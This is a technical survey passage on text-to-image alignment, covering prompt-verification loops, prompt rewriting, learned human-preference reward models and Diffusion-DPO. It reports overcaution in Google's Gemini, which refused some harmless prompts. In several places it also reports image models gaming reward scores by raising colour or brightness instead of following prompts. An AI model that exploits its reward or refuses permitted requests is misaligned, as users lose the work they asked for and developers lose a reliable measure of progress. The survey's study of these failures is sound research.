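In EPIC, the team's own method, a language model first turns the prompt into a fixed list of checks and writes several rewordings of the prompt. For the birds on the fence, the checks would cover the number of birds, their position and both colours. After generating a picture, the program uses an object detector to count the birds, compares image regions with text to check the colours, and uses outlines and depth estimates to check the positions. It then marks each requirement as satisfied, uncertain or violated.

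If the image had a fourth bird, the program would edit the image to remove it. If the birds were beside the fence instead of on it, the program would usually start again from another rewording of the prompt, because an edit rarely fixes a layout. RAISE, by contrast, revises its list of requirements after each round, so one mistaken check can change what it looks for next.

EPIC's checks are conservative. In a sample audited with GPT-5.6 Sol, they confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures had met, so EPIC keeps using computation on some pictures that are already correct. Without the rewordings, accuracy fell sharply, to 59.71%.

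The improvement was much smaller on prompts written in ordinary language. On 600 of these from UniGenBench++, EPIC raised average accuracy from 81.07% to 83.34%, while T2I-Copilot reached 85.80% and RAISE 85.15%. None of EPIC's differences from the other methods was statistically significant. In a blind test on DrawBench, people did not significantly prefer EPIC's pictures to any other method's. EPIC was designed to check the kinds of requirement that GenEval 2 combines, so its large gain there is a poor predictor of its gain in everyday use.

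The compute needed for extra runs also depends on the image model. At the default settings that Hu and colleagues list, FLUX.2-klein-9B needs four denoising steps per picture and FLUX.2 dev needs 50, so generating 32 pictures takes 128 steps with klein and 1,600 with dev.

### What a rewriter contributes

DALL·E 3 was trained mostly on long captions, which look unlike the short prompts people usually type. To close this gap, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand each prompt into a detailed description of 15 to 80 words. With the expanded prompts, DALL·E 3's score on DrawBench rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, even though the judge still compared the pictures with the original prompts. DALL·E 2 gained only 3.4 points and Stable Diffusion XL 4.2, perhaps because they had not been trained on long captions.

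A newer language model can also work out what the picture should contain. Hu and colleagues had two models rewrite GenOlympiad prompts, then gave the rewritten prompts to GPT-Image-2.5. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while rewriting by PromptEnhancer-32B, a model designed for rewriting image prompts, raised it to 15.1. The last column shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it drew the pictures itself by writing code.

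| Ability | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | With PromptEnhancer-32B | With GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
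| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All tasks | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

Latent computation improved most because the rewriter can do the calculation before drawing begins. Given a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131, a rewriter could specify sixteen sixes and seven fives. The image model still has to draw the right number of each, but it no longer has to find a combination that works. Similarly, the rewriter can compose twelve rhyming lines for the image model to copy.

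Spatial tasks are harder to simplify in this way. A fuller description of three-point perspective still leaves the image model to construct it, whereas a program can calculate the lines exactly. Hu and colleagues call the gain on spatial tasks very limited, but the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, while the relaxed score barely changed. With roughly 90 tasks per ability, that fall is only a few pictures, so it is weak evidence that rewriting does harm.

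PromptEnhancer's overall gain of 0.2 is smaller than the difference between two runs of GPT-Image-2.5 without rewriting. Longer or tidier prompts evidently don't help much on these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to reason is the most likely reason for its success. But the two rewriters also had different instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of reasoning ability.

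The size of the gain is surprising because Hu and colleagues told the agent that drafted the benchmark's tasks to avoid problems that a language model could solve and turn into a simple description. One of their examples of a bad task asked for the water levels in three cups after eight seconds under taps running at different speeds.

### What a rewriter adds

Expanding a short prompt adds details that the user didn't mention. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL·E 3 and printed some of the rewritten prompts. A request for "a group of rich people" became a description of a diverse group in evening dress outside a mansion at sunset. Users with no particular picture in mind may welcome the added details, but those who wanted a different scene, such as rich people at breakfast, would have to correct them.

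These additions can become permanent if developers train an image model on rewritten prompts. Li and colleagues, who worked with the three text encoders described above, studied self-training in which a vision-language model acts as a critic. If an image model draws three monkeys for "four brown monkeys", the critic writes a fuller prompt with the right number. The image model then learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the fuller one. But in 59% to 74% of its revisions, the critic also added an unrequested setting or lighting.

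To see what the image model absorbed, the team told the critic to include a warm sunset in every revision. Sunsets then rose from 2.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's test pictures to over 80%. Their remedy, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's prompt that differ only in the disputed detail, such as "four" and "three":

training target = prediction for the original prompt + weight × (prediction with "four" − prediction with "three")

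Both versions contain the sunset, so it largely cancels out and mainly the correction remains. With this method, sunsets stayed below 4%. Accuracy on GenEval 2 prompts outside the training set rose by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image-2512, 11.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.9 for FLUX.2-klein.

### Gemini's pictures of people

The problem of unrequested additions came to public attention in February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse groups if asked for Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

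Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. The tuning had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, including those with a specific historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. The failure to follow prompts came from an attempt to improve the default pictures, and the refusals came from an attempt to enforce content limits.

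Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that Gemini had been rewriting prompts to make the people in its pictures more diverse, and that ChatGPT did the same with DALL·E 3. Raghavan's post does not mention prompt rewriting. The explanation fits the pictures, but Google's phrase "our tuning" could also cover changes to the image model itself.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites prompts to add detail, vary the people shown and enforce some content limits. Without intervention, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to look white, female and young. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that weren't human. A second round of rewriting followed the company's guidelines more closely, scoring 77.1 against 64.0 on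 an internal scale, but OpenAI launched without it because of the added delay and other trade-offs.

These disclosures describe DALL·E 3 at its launch, and OpenAI's current image products may rewrite prompts differently. To tell whether a particular detail came from the rewriting or from the image model, a user needs to see the rewritten prompt, as Baum and Villasenor did in 2024. When they entered "a successful person" 20 times, every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned age, sex or ethnicity, so those details had come from the image model.

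## ImageReward and the scoring of images by learned human preference

Better captions and fuller prompts describe an image in more detail, but they don't include which of several images people prefer. Researchers collect these preferences by showing people two or more images made for the same prompt and recording which one they choose. They then train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each image for its prompt. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many images, to compare image models or to train them.

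Within a few months of each other in 2023, several teams built models that score images by learned human preference. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) described theirs, *ImageReward*, as the first general-purpose one for text-to-image generation.

### Who compared the images, and under what rules

The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, selected 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had given to Stable Diffusion. Each prompt came with four to nine images. A commercial annotation company supplied the annotators, nearly all of them college-educated. Candidates studied guidelines and took a test, and those whose choices agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators were rejected. One person judged all the images for each prompt, and an inspector checked the result. After two months, the team had 136,892 usable comparisons for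 8,878 prompts.

The annotators first flagged prompts that were unclear or harmful. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 on its match with the text, on its fidelity (whether objects had their proper shape, without errors) and overall. They also ticked boxes for specific problems. Malformed bodies were by far the most common, appearing in about 21% of images. Finally, they sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. Each pair of images in different slots makes one comparison, so nine images can yield up to 32 comparisons.

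These criteria often conflict, and the guidelines include rules for such cases. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank the match with the text. For the prompt about three yellow birds on a red fence, a picture of three birds with badly deformed wings should normally rank below an undistorted picture of four. If the wings are only slightly wrong, the picture of three should rank higher. A less toxic picture should rank above a more toxic one that fits the prompt better.

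### From choices to scores

A comparison records which picture won, but not by how much. To turn many such results into scores, Xu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have known since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the network's score for a picture given the prompt. If picture A scores 1.2 and picture B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings follow the same curve, with a difference of 1 here corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

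The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the preferred picture and lowering the other. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the rejected picture, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Choices to which the network gave a low probability therefore change it most. If ten people judge the same pair and seven choose A, the total loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of 0.7. A small gap between two scores can therefore mean that the pictures are similar or that people disagree about them.

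ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines image and text features by cross-attention, and adds a small network on top that outputs the score. The model overfitted quickly, so the team froze 70% of BLIP's layers.

### How well ImageReward predicted new choices

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts kept out of training. Its choice matched the annotator's 65.14% of the time, compared with 57.35% for a predictor of aesthetic quality, 54.82% for CLIP score, and 50% for random guessing.

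An accuracy of 65% is close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. On 40 other prompts with 778 pairs of images, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers 71.2%. If one image in each pair is truly better and every annotator spots it with the same probability, independently of the others, that probability must be about 78% to produce 65.3% agreement. Even a perfect scorer would then match a single annotator only about 78% of the time. A perfect scorer would probably have done somewhat better on the actual test, because the team took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

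A single annotator matched the majority choice only 53.9% of the time, which is puzzling because a majority is normally easier to match than another individual. With only 40 prompts, it may be safest not to rely heavily on any of these percentages.

ImageReward's modest advantage on each pair becomes more useful when there are many images to choose from. In a separate test with eight images per prompt, its top choice was the annotators' favourite 39.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for CLIP score and 12.5% for a random choice. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy on pairs by only two percentage points.

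### PickScore, the HPS series and larger networks

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and kept doing so until the visitor changed the prompt. These judges knew what they had hoped to see, which a paid annotator can only guess from the prompt. PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on these choices, predicted them with 70.5% accuracy. The "human experts", friends and colleagues of the researchers, reached 68.0%. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test because ties earn half a point, so neither figure is directly comparable with ImageReward's.

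An open website gives researchers less control over the data. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that 34.9% of the Pick-a-Pic examples used prompts that appeared more than 50 times. DiffusionDB has a different bias, since 15% of its prompts name one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. For their own scorer, HPS v2, Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove such style words from the prompts. They also used images from nine models, along with real photographs, whereas the first version of HPS used only images from Stable Diffusion.

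HPS v2 matched 83.3% of human choices on its own test set but only 65.7% on ImageReward's, probably mainly because its own test set has easier pairs. Wu and colleagues had ten people judge each group of test images and found that agreement depended on which models had made the images. Agreement was 93.1% when people compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much older GLIDE, but 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of human agreement on the same pairs.

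*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. It also handles disagreement between annotators in two ways. First, 9 to 19 people judged each pair of pictures, and the team kept only pairs where their choices gave more than 95% confidence in the winner. (Part of the data comes instead from users of the image generator Midjourney, with one person making each choice.) Second, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each picture's score instead of a single number. If two pictures have means of 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.73 using the means alone, but about 0.68 if each score has a standard deviation of 1. Training can therefore increase the standard deviation for pictures that people find hard to rank, rather than force a confident score.

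UnifiedReward also builds on a vision-language model, which analyses the picture in words before scoring it (Hong, Kao et al., 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). The largest set of comparisons belongs to Arena, the company behind the LMArena voting site. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) describes a reward model trained on Arena's votes from April 2025 to June 2026.

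| Reward model | Who judged | Comparisons | Source of the images | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators, one per prompt | 137,000 | Stable Diffusion | BLIP |
| PickScore | Users of a web app, on their own prompts | 584,000 | Versions of Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | 798,000 | Nine models and real photographs | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 16 models and real photographs | Qwen2-VL |
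| Arena reward model | Visitors to a voting site | About 5 million | More than 100 models | Qwen3.6-27B |

The older scorers remain in use in 2026. Ban and colleagues, for example, trained image models on PickScore alongside their own scorer. Among scorers based on vision-language models, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are the usual reference points. Several teams have proposed alternatives this year. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reuses an image generator's internal representations. *DyCoRM* (2026) scores a picture on whichever criterion the user states, and *RubricRM* (2026) derives a new set of criteria and judges pictures against them.

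### What recent tests of reward models show

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of images with a known human preference. The MMRB2 benchmark has 1,000 such pairs for text-to-image generation. *RubricRM* reports wrong preference labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench, another common benchmark, and uses a filtered version. There are also narrower sets, such as the 365 human-checked pairs in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026). One image in each pair was generated from the correct prompt and the other from an altered one.

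Two generated images tend to differ in beauty as well as content, so a correct choice between them doesn't show that the scorer recognised the content. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing one image with two prompts, one right and one wrong. The image's beauty then can't help the scorer choose, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on three of the paper's tests, next to the result on ImageReward's human preferences.

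| Scorer | Human preference | Who does what to whom (Winoground) | Position of objects (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

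The first column shows that preference prediction has improved little. HPSv3 uses more than eight times as many comparisons as ImageReward and a much stronger network, yet it scores only 1.7 points higher on ImageReward's test. Disagreement between people probably explains much of why the gain is so small.

The other columns are more worrying for improving prompt following, because they show that ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 can hardly detect whether one object is above or below another. An image model can't learn where to put a mug from a score that barely changes when the mug moves from the left of a plate to the right. ImageReward did much better with added content, rejecting captions with an added object or attribute 96.1% of the time.

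Su and colleagues also argue that preference training damages a vision-language model, since HPSv3 does worse on these three tests than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last model in the table. The comparison is not quite fair, because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting model, while Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 started from the earlier Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues' own training runs give better evidence. A small Qwen3 model lost much of its visual understanding as it learned from ImageReward's data, and updating only a few layers or a small number of weights did little to prevent this.

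Learned preference models are also weak at detecting visible flaws. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had obvious errors, such as a duplicated limb, and the other had none. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of cases, with ties counted as half. UnifiedReward reached 65%, but it gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. HPS reached 53%, which is close to chance.

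### What a single score mixes together

Beauty accounts for a large part of these scores. On the HPS v2 test set, the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, matched 76.8% of human choices. ImageReward matched 74.0%, and two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. A scorer can therefore do well on that test without measuring how well an image matches its prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, and that these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

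The scores differ in how much they reflect safety. ImageReward's annotators had instructions to rank harmless pictures first. The Pick-a-Pic team removed prompts containing sexual phrases and banned users who generated such content, and Wu and colleagues also filtered out explicit prompts. PickScore and HPS v2 therefore had few training examples in which a forbidden picture was ranked below an acceptable one. A high score from either is poor evidence that a picture stays within content limits.

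The score also reflects the taste of the people who made the comparisons, and a different group might well have produced different scores. ImageReward's annotators could consult a Chinese machine translation of each prompt, and their guidelines on nudity mention what is considered inappropriate in a Chinese setting. Of the 57 people who worked on HPS v2, 50 were between 18 and 35. To work on HPSv3, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs.

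Averaging hides differences even within a group. Suppose half the annotators always prefer a photograph and the other half always prefer a painting. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when both pictures have the same score, as they would if every annotator were indifferent. HPSv3's filter would remove this pair. One alternative is to fit a separate score for each person, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for 631 users with the user identifiers in Pick-a-Pic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several.

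### Why the mixture matters in training

If a score is biased towards warm light, a developer who only uses it to rank finished pictures will make some poor choices, but an image model trained on it may change every picture it makes. For example, suppose the score rises by 0.5 for warmer light and by 0.3 for the right number of birds. A model that controls light well but can't count can easily gain the 0.5 but not the 0.3, so training is likely to make the light warmer and leave the number of birds wrong.

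Xu and colleagues were among the first to train on such a score, with a method they call reward feedback learning. The method runs the denoiser to a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40, predicts the finished picture from there and scores it. It then traces the score back through that step and adjusts the weights to raise the score. It uses late steps because ImageReward's scores did not reliably separate good pictures from bad ones before about step 30. To limit overfitting, the training also includes the ordinary denoising loss on captioned pictures. People preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the original in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

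A mixed score can improve the pictures overall, but an overall preference doesn't show which quality improved. Later work also found that models can exploit these scores. Hong and colleagues used HPS alone to train Janus-Pro, a model that builds images piece by piece rather than by denoising. Its pictures became more colourful but matched the prompt less well.

### Separate scores still need weights

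*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues against using a single score because nobody can tell what it rewards, and an image model can raise it by changing brightness or saturation without following the prompt. The paper instead proposes a list of written rules, each with its own weight. With separate scores, a developer can see when images have become more beautiful but less accurate in the number of objects they show, and correct for it.

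Ban and colleagues tried this on FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram-4 with three scores. The first came from Arena's reward model. The second worked like TIFA, using 182,000 questions about the content requested in 10,000 training prompts. The third checked for unwanted additions, but only when the prompt's writer seemed to want exactly what they wrote, because an unrequested figure on an Impressionist country road may be a reasonable artistic choice. The team also cancelled any positive preference score when a separate check found a known trick.

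On Arena's public leaderboard, FLUX.2 dev rose 69 points after training, from 1,133 to 1,202. With that lead, the trained model should beat the original in about 60% of comparisons. Ideogram-4 gained only 20 points, from 1,204 to 1,224, and its new score has a margin of error of 13 points. Most of the team works for Arena, and visitors to its site cast both the votes used for training and the votes that determined these scores. The results are good evidence that the method produces images Arena's voters like, but they don't measure prompt following separately.

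Even with separate scores, training still needs a single number to increase, so somebody has to decide how much each score counts. Ban and colleagues subtract the average from each score, divide by its spread and add the results with a weight of 1. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it can affect which picture scores higher. Suppose that, after this rescaling, an attractive picture with four birds gets 1.0 for preference and −0.5 for content, while a duller one with three gets −0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the four-bird picture scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.4. If content counts double, it scores lower, by 0.0 to 1.0. Somebody also has to decide when a score applies. The language model that labelled prompts as strict or not agreed with two members of the team on 89.5% of the prompts.

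Su and colleagues kept a single score and changed the training data. They mixed ordinary preference pairs with pairs that share one image but have different prompts, so that some of the training signal depends on content alone. Selecting images with the resulting scorer raised GenEval results by 4.0% on average, and training on it raised them by 5.5%. The proportion of each kind of pair has much the same effect as explicit weights would.

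A weighted sum suits beauty and prompt following, because most users would accept less of one for more of the other. It suits content limits less well, because a sufficiently attractive picture can make up for a breach. Even ImageReward's rule that harmless pictures come first becomes only a difference in scores in the trained network, and other qualities may outweigh it. A developer who wants a limit to hold regardless of the picture's other merits has to enforce it outside the sum.

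## Diffusion-DPO, or tuning on image pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) tunes the image model directly on people's choices, so it needs no reward model. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, the picture a person preferred (the winner) and the picture they rejected (the loser).

### Reward minus a penalty for change

A developer who tunes a model on a reward wants higher scores without wrecking what the model has already learned. The usual compromise is to maximise

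average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the images the tuned model generates. It is zero only if the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

The direct method began with language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem, written here for pictures:

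new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward / β) over every possible picture for the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why this choice is best, we can call the right-hand side the target and rewrite the objective as β × log Z minus β times the divergence of the new model from the target. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the new model matches the target.

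Suppose a model can draw only two pictures for "three yellow birds". It draws three birds with probability 0.2 and four birds with probability 0.8, and the rewards are 1 and 0 respectively. With β = 1, tuning raises the probability of the correct picture to 0.40. With β = 0.25 it rises to 0.93, and with β = 10 only to 0.22. If the original model never drew three birds, the probability would stay at zero however large the reward. In theory, this kind of tuning only changes how often a model draws pictures it could already draw.

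### How the reward model cancels out

Nobody can compute Z for real images, because it is a sum over every possible picture. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into the probability of a choice, uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both pictures because they share a prompt, so it cancels:

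P(winner preferred) = σ(β × [log(new / old) for the winner − log(new / old) for the loser])

In the example with β = 1, the log ratio is 0.70 for the picture with three birds and −0.30 for the one with four. The difference of 1 equals the gap between the two rewards, so the change in the model's probabilities contains the same information as the reward. This change is often called the implicit reward.

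Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss that reward models use, −log σ(…), and trains the generating model with that loss. It needs no separate scorer and no new samples during training. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the update is larger when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control.

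### From probabilities to denoising errors

A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the product is the probability of the whole response. The probability of a diffusion model's image can't be computed this way, because the model reaches the image through a long series of noisy versions, and countless different series could end in the same image. *DeDPO* (2026) describes the likelihood of the full series as intractable, which is why the method needs an approximation.

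Diffusion-DPO uses the link between denoising error and likelihood: a model that removes noise from a picture more accurately gives it, roughly, a higher probability. The method therefore replaces log(new / old) with the improvement in denoising error over a frozen copy of the original model. One update works as follows:

1. The program takes a preference pair, picks a random step number and mixes that amount of noise into both pictures.
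2. The model being tuned and the frozen copy each estimate the noise in both.
3. For each picture, the program subtracts the frozen copy's squared error from the tuned model's. The result is the change in error.
4. It computes the loss below and adjusts the weights of the tuned model to reduce it.

loss = −log σ(−s × (change for the winner − change for the loser))

The scale factor s combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the chosen step, as the formula in *Inversion-DPO* (2025) shows. It has to be large because tuning changes the errors only slightly. The table shows the loss with s = 1,000.

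| Change in the winner's error | Change in the loser's error | Argument of σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −0.001 | +0.001 | 2 | 0.13 |
| −0.003 | −0.001 | 2 | 0.13 |
| +0.001 | +0.003 | 2 | 0.13 |

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If the winner's error falls by 0.001 and the loser's rises by 0.001, the argument is 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. The last row has the same loss even though the model has become worse at denoising both pictures. The preferred picture can thus become less likely while the loss falls.

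### When both errors rise

This happens in practice. When Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion-SDPO*, the gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on. DPO has the same problem in language models, where it tends to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026).

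Two pictures for the same prompt have a lot in common, so a change in the weights that makes the model worse at producing the loser often makes it worse at producing the winner too. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two grows, so training never stops pushing them apart.

The error on the winner can rise even when training is going well. In the ideal solution, a picture gains probability only if its reward exceeds β × log Z, a kind of average for the prompt. If both pictures are poor by the model's own standard, both should become less likely and better pictures more likely. But the loss depends only on these two pictures, so developers have to look at new samples to find out whether the probability has gone to better pictures or worse ones.

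Fu and colleagues' remedy reduces the loser's influence whenever it would harm the winner. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which each rises fastest. The largest safe weight for the loser's part of the update is

(g_w · g_w) / (g_w · g_l)

Suppose the upper product is 4 and the lower one is 6. The winner's part of the update lowers the winner's error by 4 units, and the loser's part, at full weight, raises it by 6, so the error rises by 2 overall. Weighting the loser's part by two thirds or less keeps the error from rising. If the lower product is zero or negative, the loser's part doesn't raise the winner's error at any weight.

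This calculation holds only for very small updates. Comparing the gradients of all the weights would also take a lot of computation, so the method uses gradients of the model's output and adds a safety margin. It is therefore a sensible precaution but not a strict guarantee. Fu and colleagues report better automatic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Ovis-U1, a model that both generates and edits images.

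### Results on SDXL

The best-known test of Diffusion-DPO tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Removing ties, about 12% of the comparisons, left 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, or roughly 14 pairs per prompt.

Diffusion-DPO takes a lot of computation to train. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) reports training SDXL with its own method in about 140 GPU-hours on A100s. It cites a comparison in which Diffusion-DPO needed up to nearly five times as many GPU-hours on the faster H100.

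*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares the tuned model with the original on three sets of prompts. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.76, while the aesthetic score stayed at 5.99. On the other two sets, ImageReward rose sharply and the aesthetic score rose only slightly. MaPO, a variant that drops the frozen copy, had the highest aesthetic score on Pick-a-Pic prompts, 6.12, but reached only 0.62 on ImageReward.

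Studies usually ask human judges which picture they prefer overall, which looks better and which follows the prompt more closely. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people these questions in a blind test with 300 prompts. Their method, also called ToPO, is a variant of Diffusion-DPO. The table shows how often people chose its pictures, with ties allowed.

| Question | ToPO against SDXL | ToPO against Diffusion-DPO |
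|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| Visual appeal | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 67.3% | 65.3% |

ToPO beat Diffusion-DPO almost as often as it beat the untuned model, which suggests that the judges saw little difference between Diffusion-DPO and the untuned model. This is weak evidence, because the judges didn't compare them directly and differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Stability AI evidently thought Diffusion-DPO worth using, since Liu and colleagues report that it applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.

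### Old pairs for a new model

Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of paired images, most of which came from other models. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, warn that pairs collected for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may no longer help with version 3, so each new model may need new pairs. If a model rarely generates images like those in a pair, learning which of the two is better does little to improve the images it does generate. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for responses sampled from the original model. When the responses came from elsewhere, they first trained the model to imitate the preferred ones, so that its output would be closer to the training data.

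Xu, Li and colleagues' results show how much the match between data and model matters. They scored 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts with ImageReward:

| Model | Untuned | Trained to imitate the winners | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Training only on the preferred images worked far better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 than training on pairs of preferred and rejected images, but it made SDXL worse. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) attributes this kind of difference to the quality of the Pick-a-Pic images, which are much better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces but not as good as SDXL's own. Training on pairs still helped SDXL, because even two mediocre images can show which of two qualities people prefer. Old pairs can therefore remain useful for newer models, although the newer the model, the less it can learn from the images themselves.

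The obvious solution is to generate new pictures during training. In every round, direct group preference optimisation (DGPO) generates a group of pictures for each prompt and scores them with a reward model or a benchmark's checks. Its loss is like Diffusion-DPO's, but weights each picture by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. The data always comes from the current model, but DGPO needs an outside scorer, which Diffusion-DPO does not, and generating the pictures is slow. In the experiments in *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026), generating and scoring took about 56% of the training time.

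Some of that time is wasted, because a prompt whose images all get the same score teaches the model almost nothing. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann trained a small text-only model to predict how large an update each prompt would produce, before any images were generated, then favoured the prompts with high predictions. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and GenEval's checks, this matched the final score of random prompt selection in about 44% of the iterations.

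### One label for every step

Diffusion-DPO applies a person's judgement of the finished picture at every noise level, from the heavy noise where the layout forms to the light noise where details form. Suppose a person prefers a picture of birds for its sharp feathers, even though the birds sit in an awkward clump at one side. At heavy noise, that preference trains the model towards the clumped layout.

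*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the single label with a judgement at each step. The program produces alternative versions of the next step from one noisy picture. A step-aware preference model, which is a reward model that can score noisy pictures, then picks a better and a worse version. Because both come from the same noisy picture, they share a layout and differ mainly in small details, so the image model learns from a narrower comparison. Training the image model requires only 4,000 prompts and no stored images, although the step-aware model learned from over 580,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

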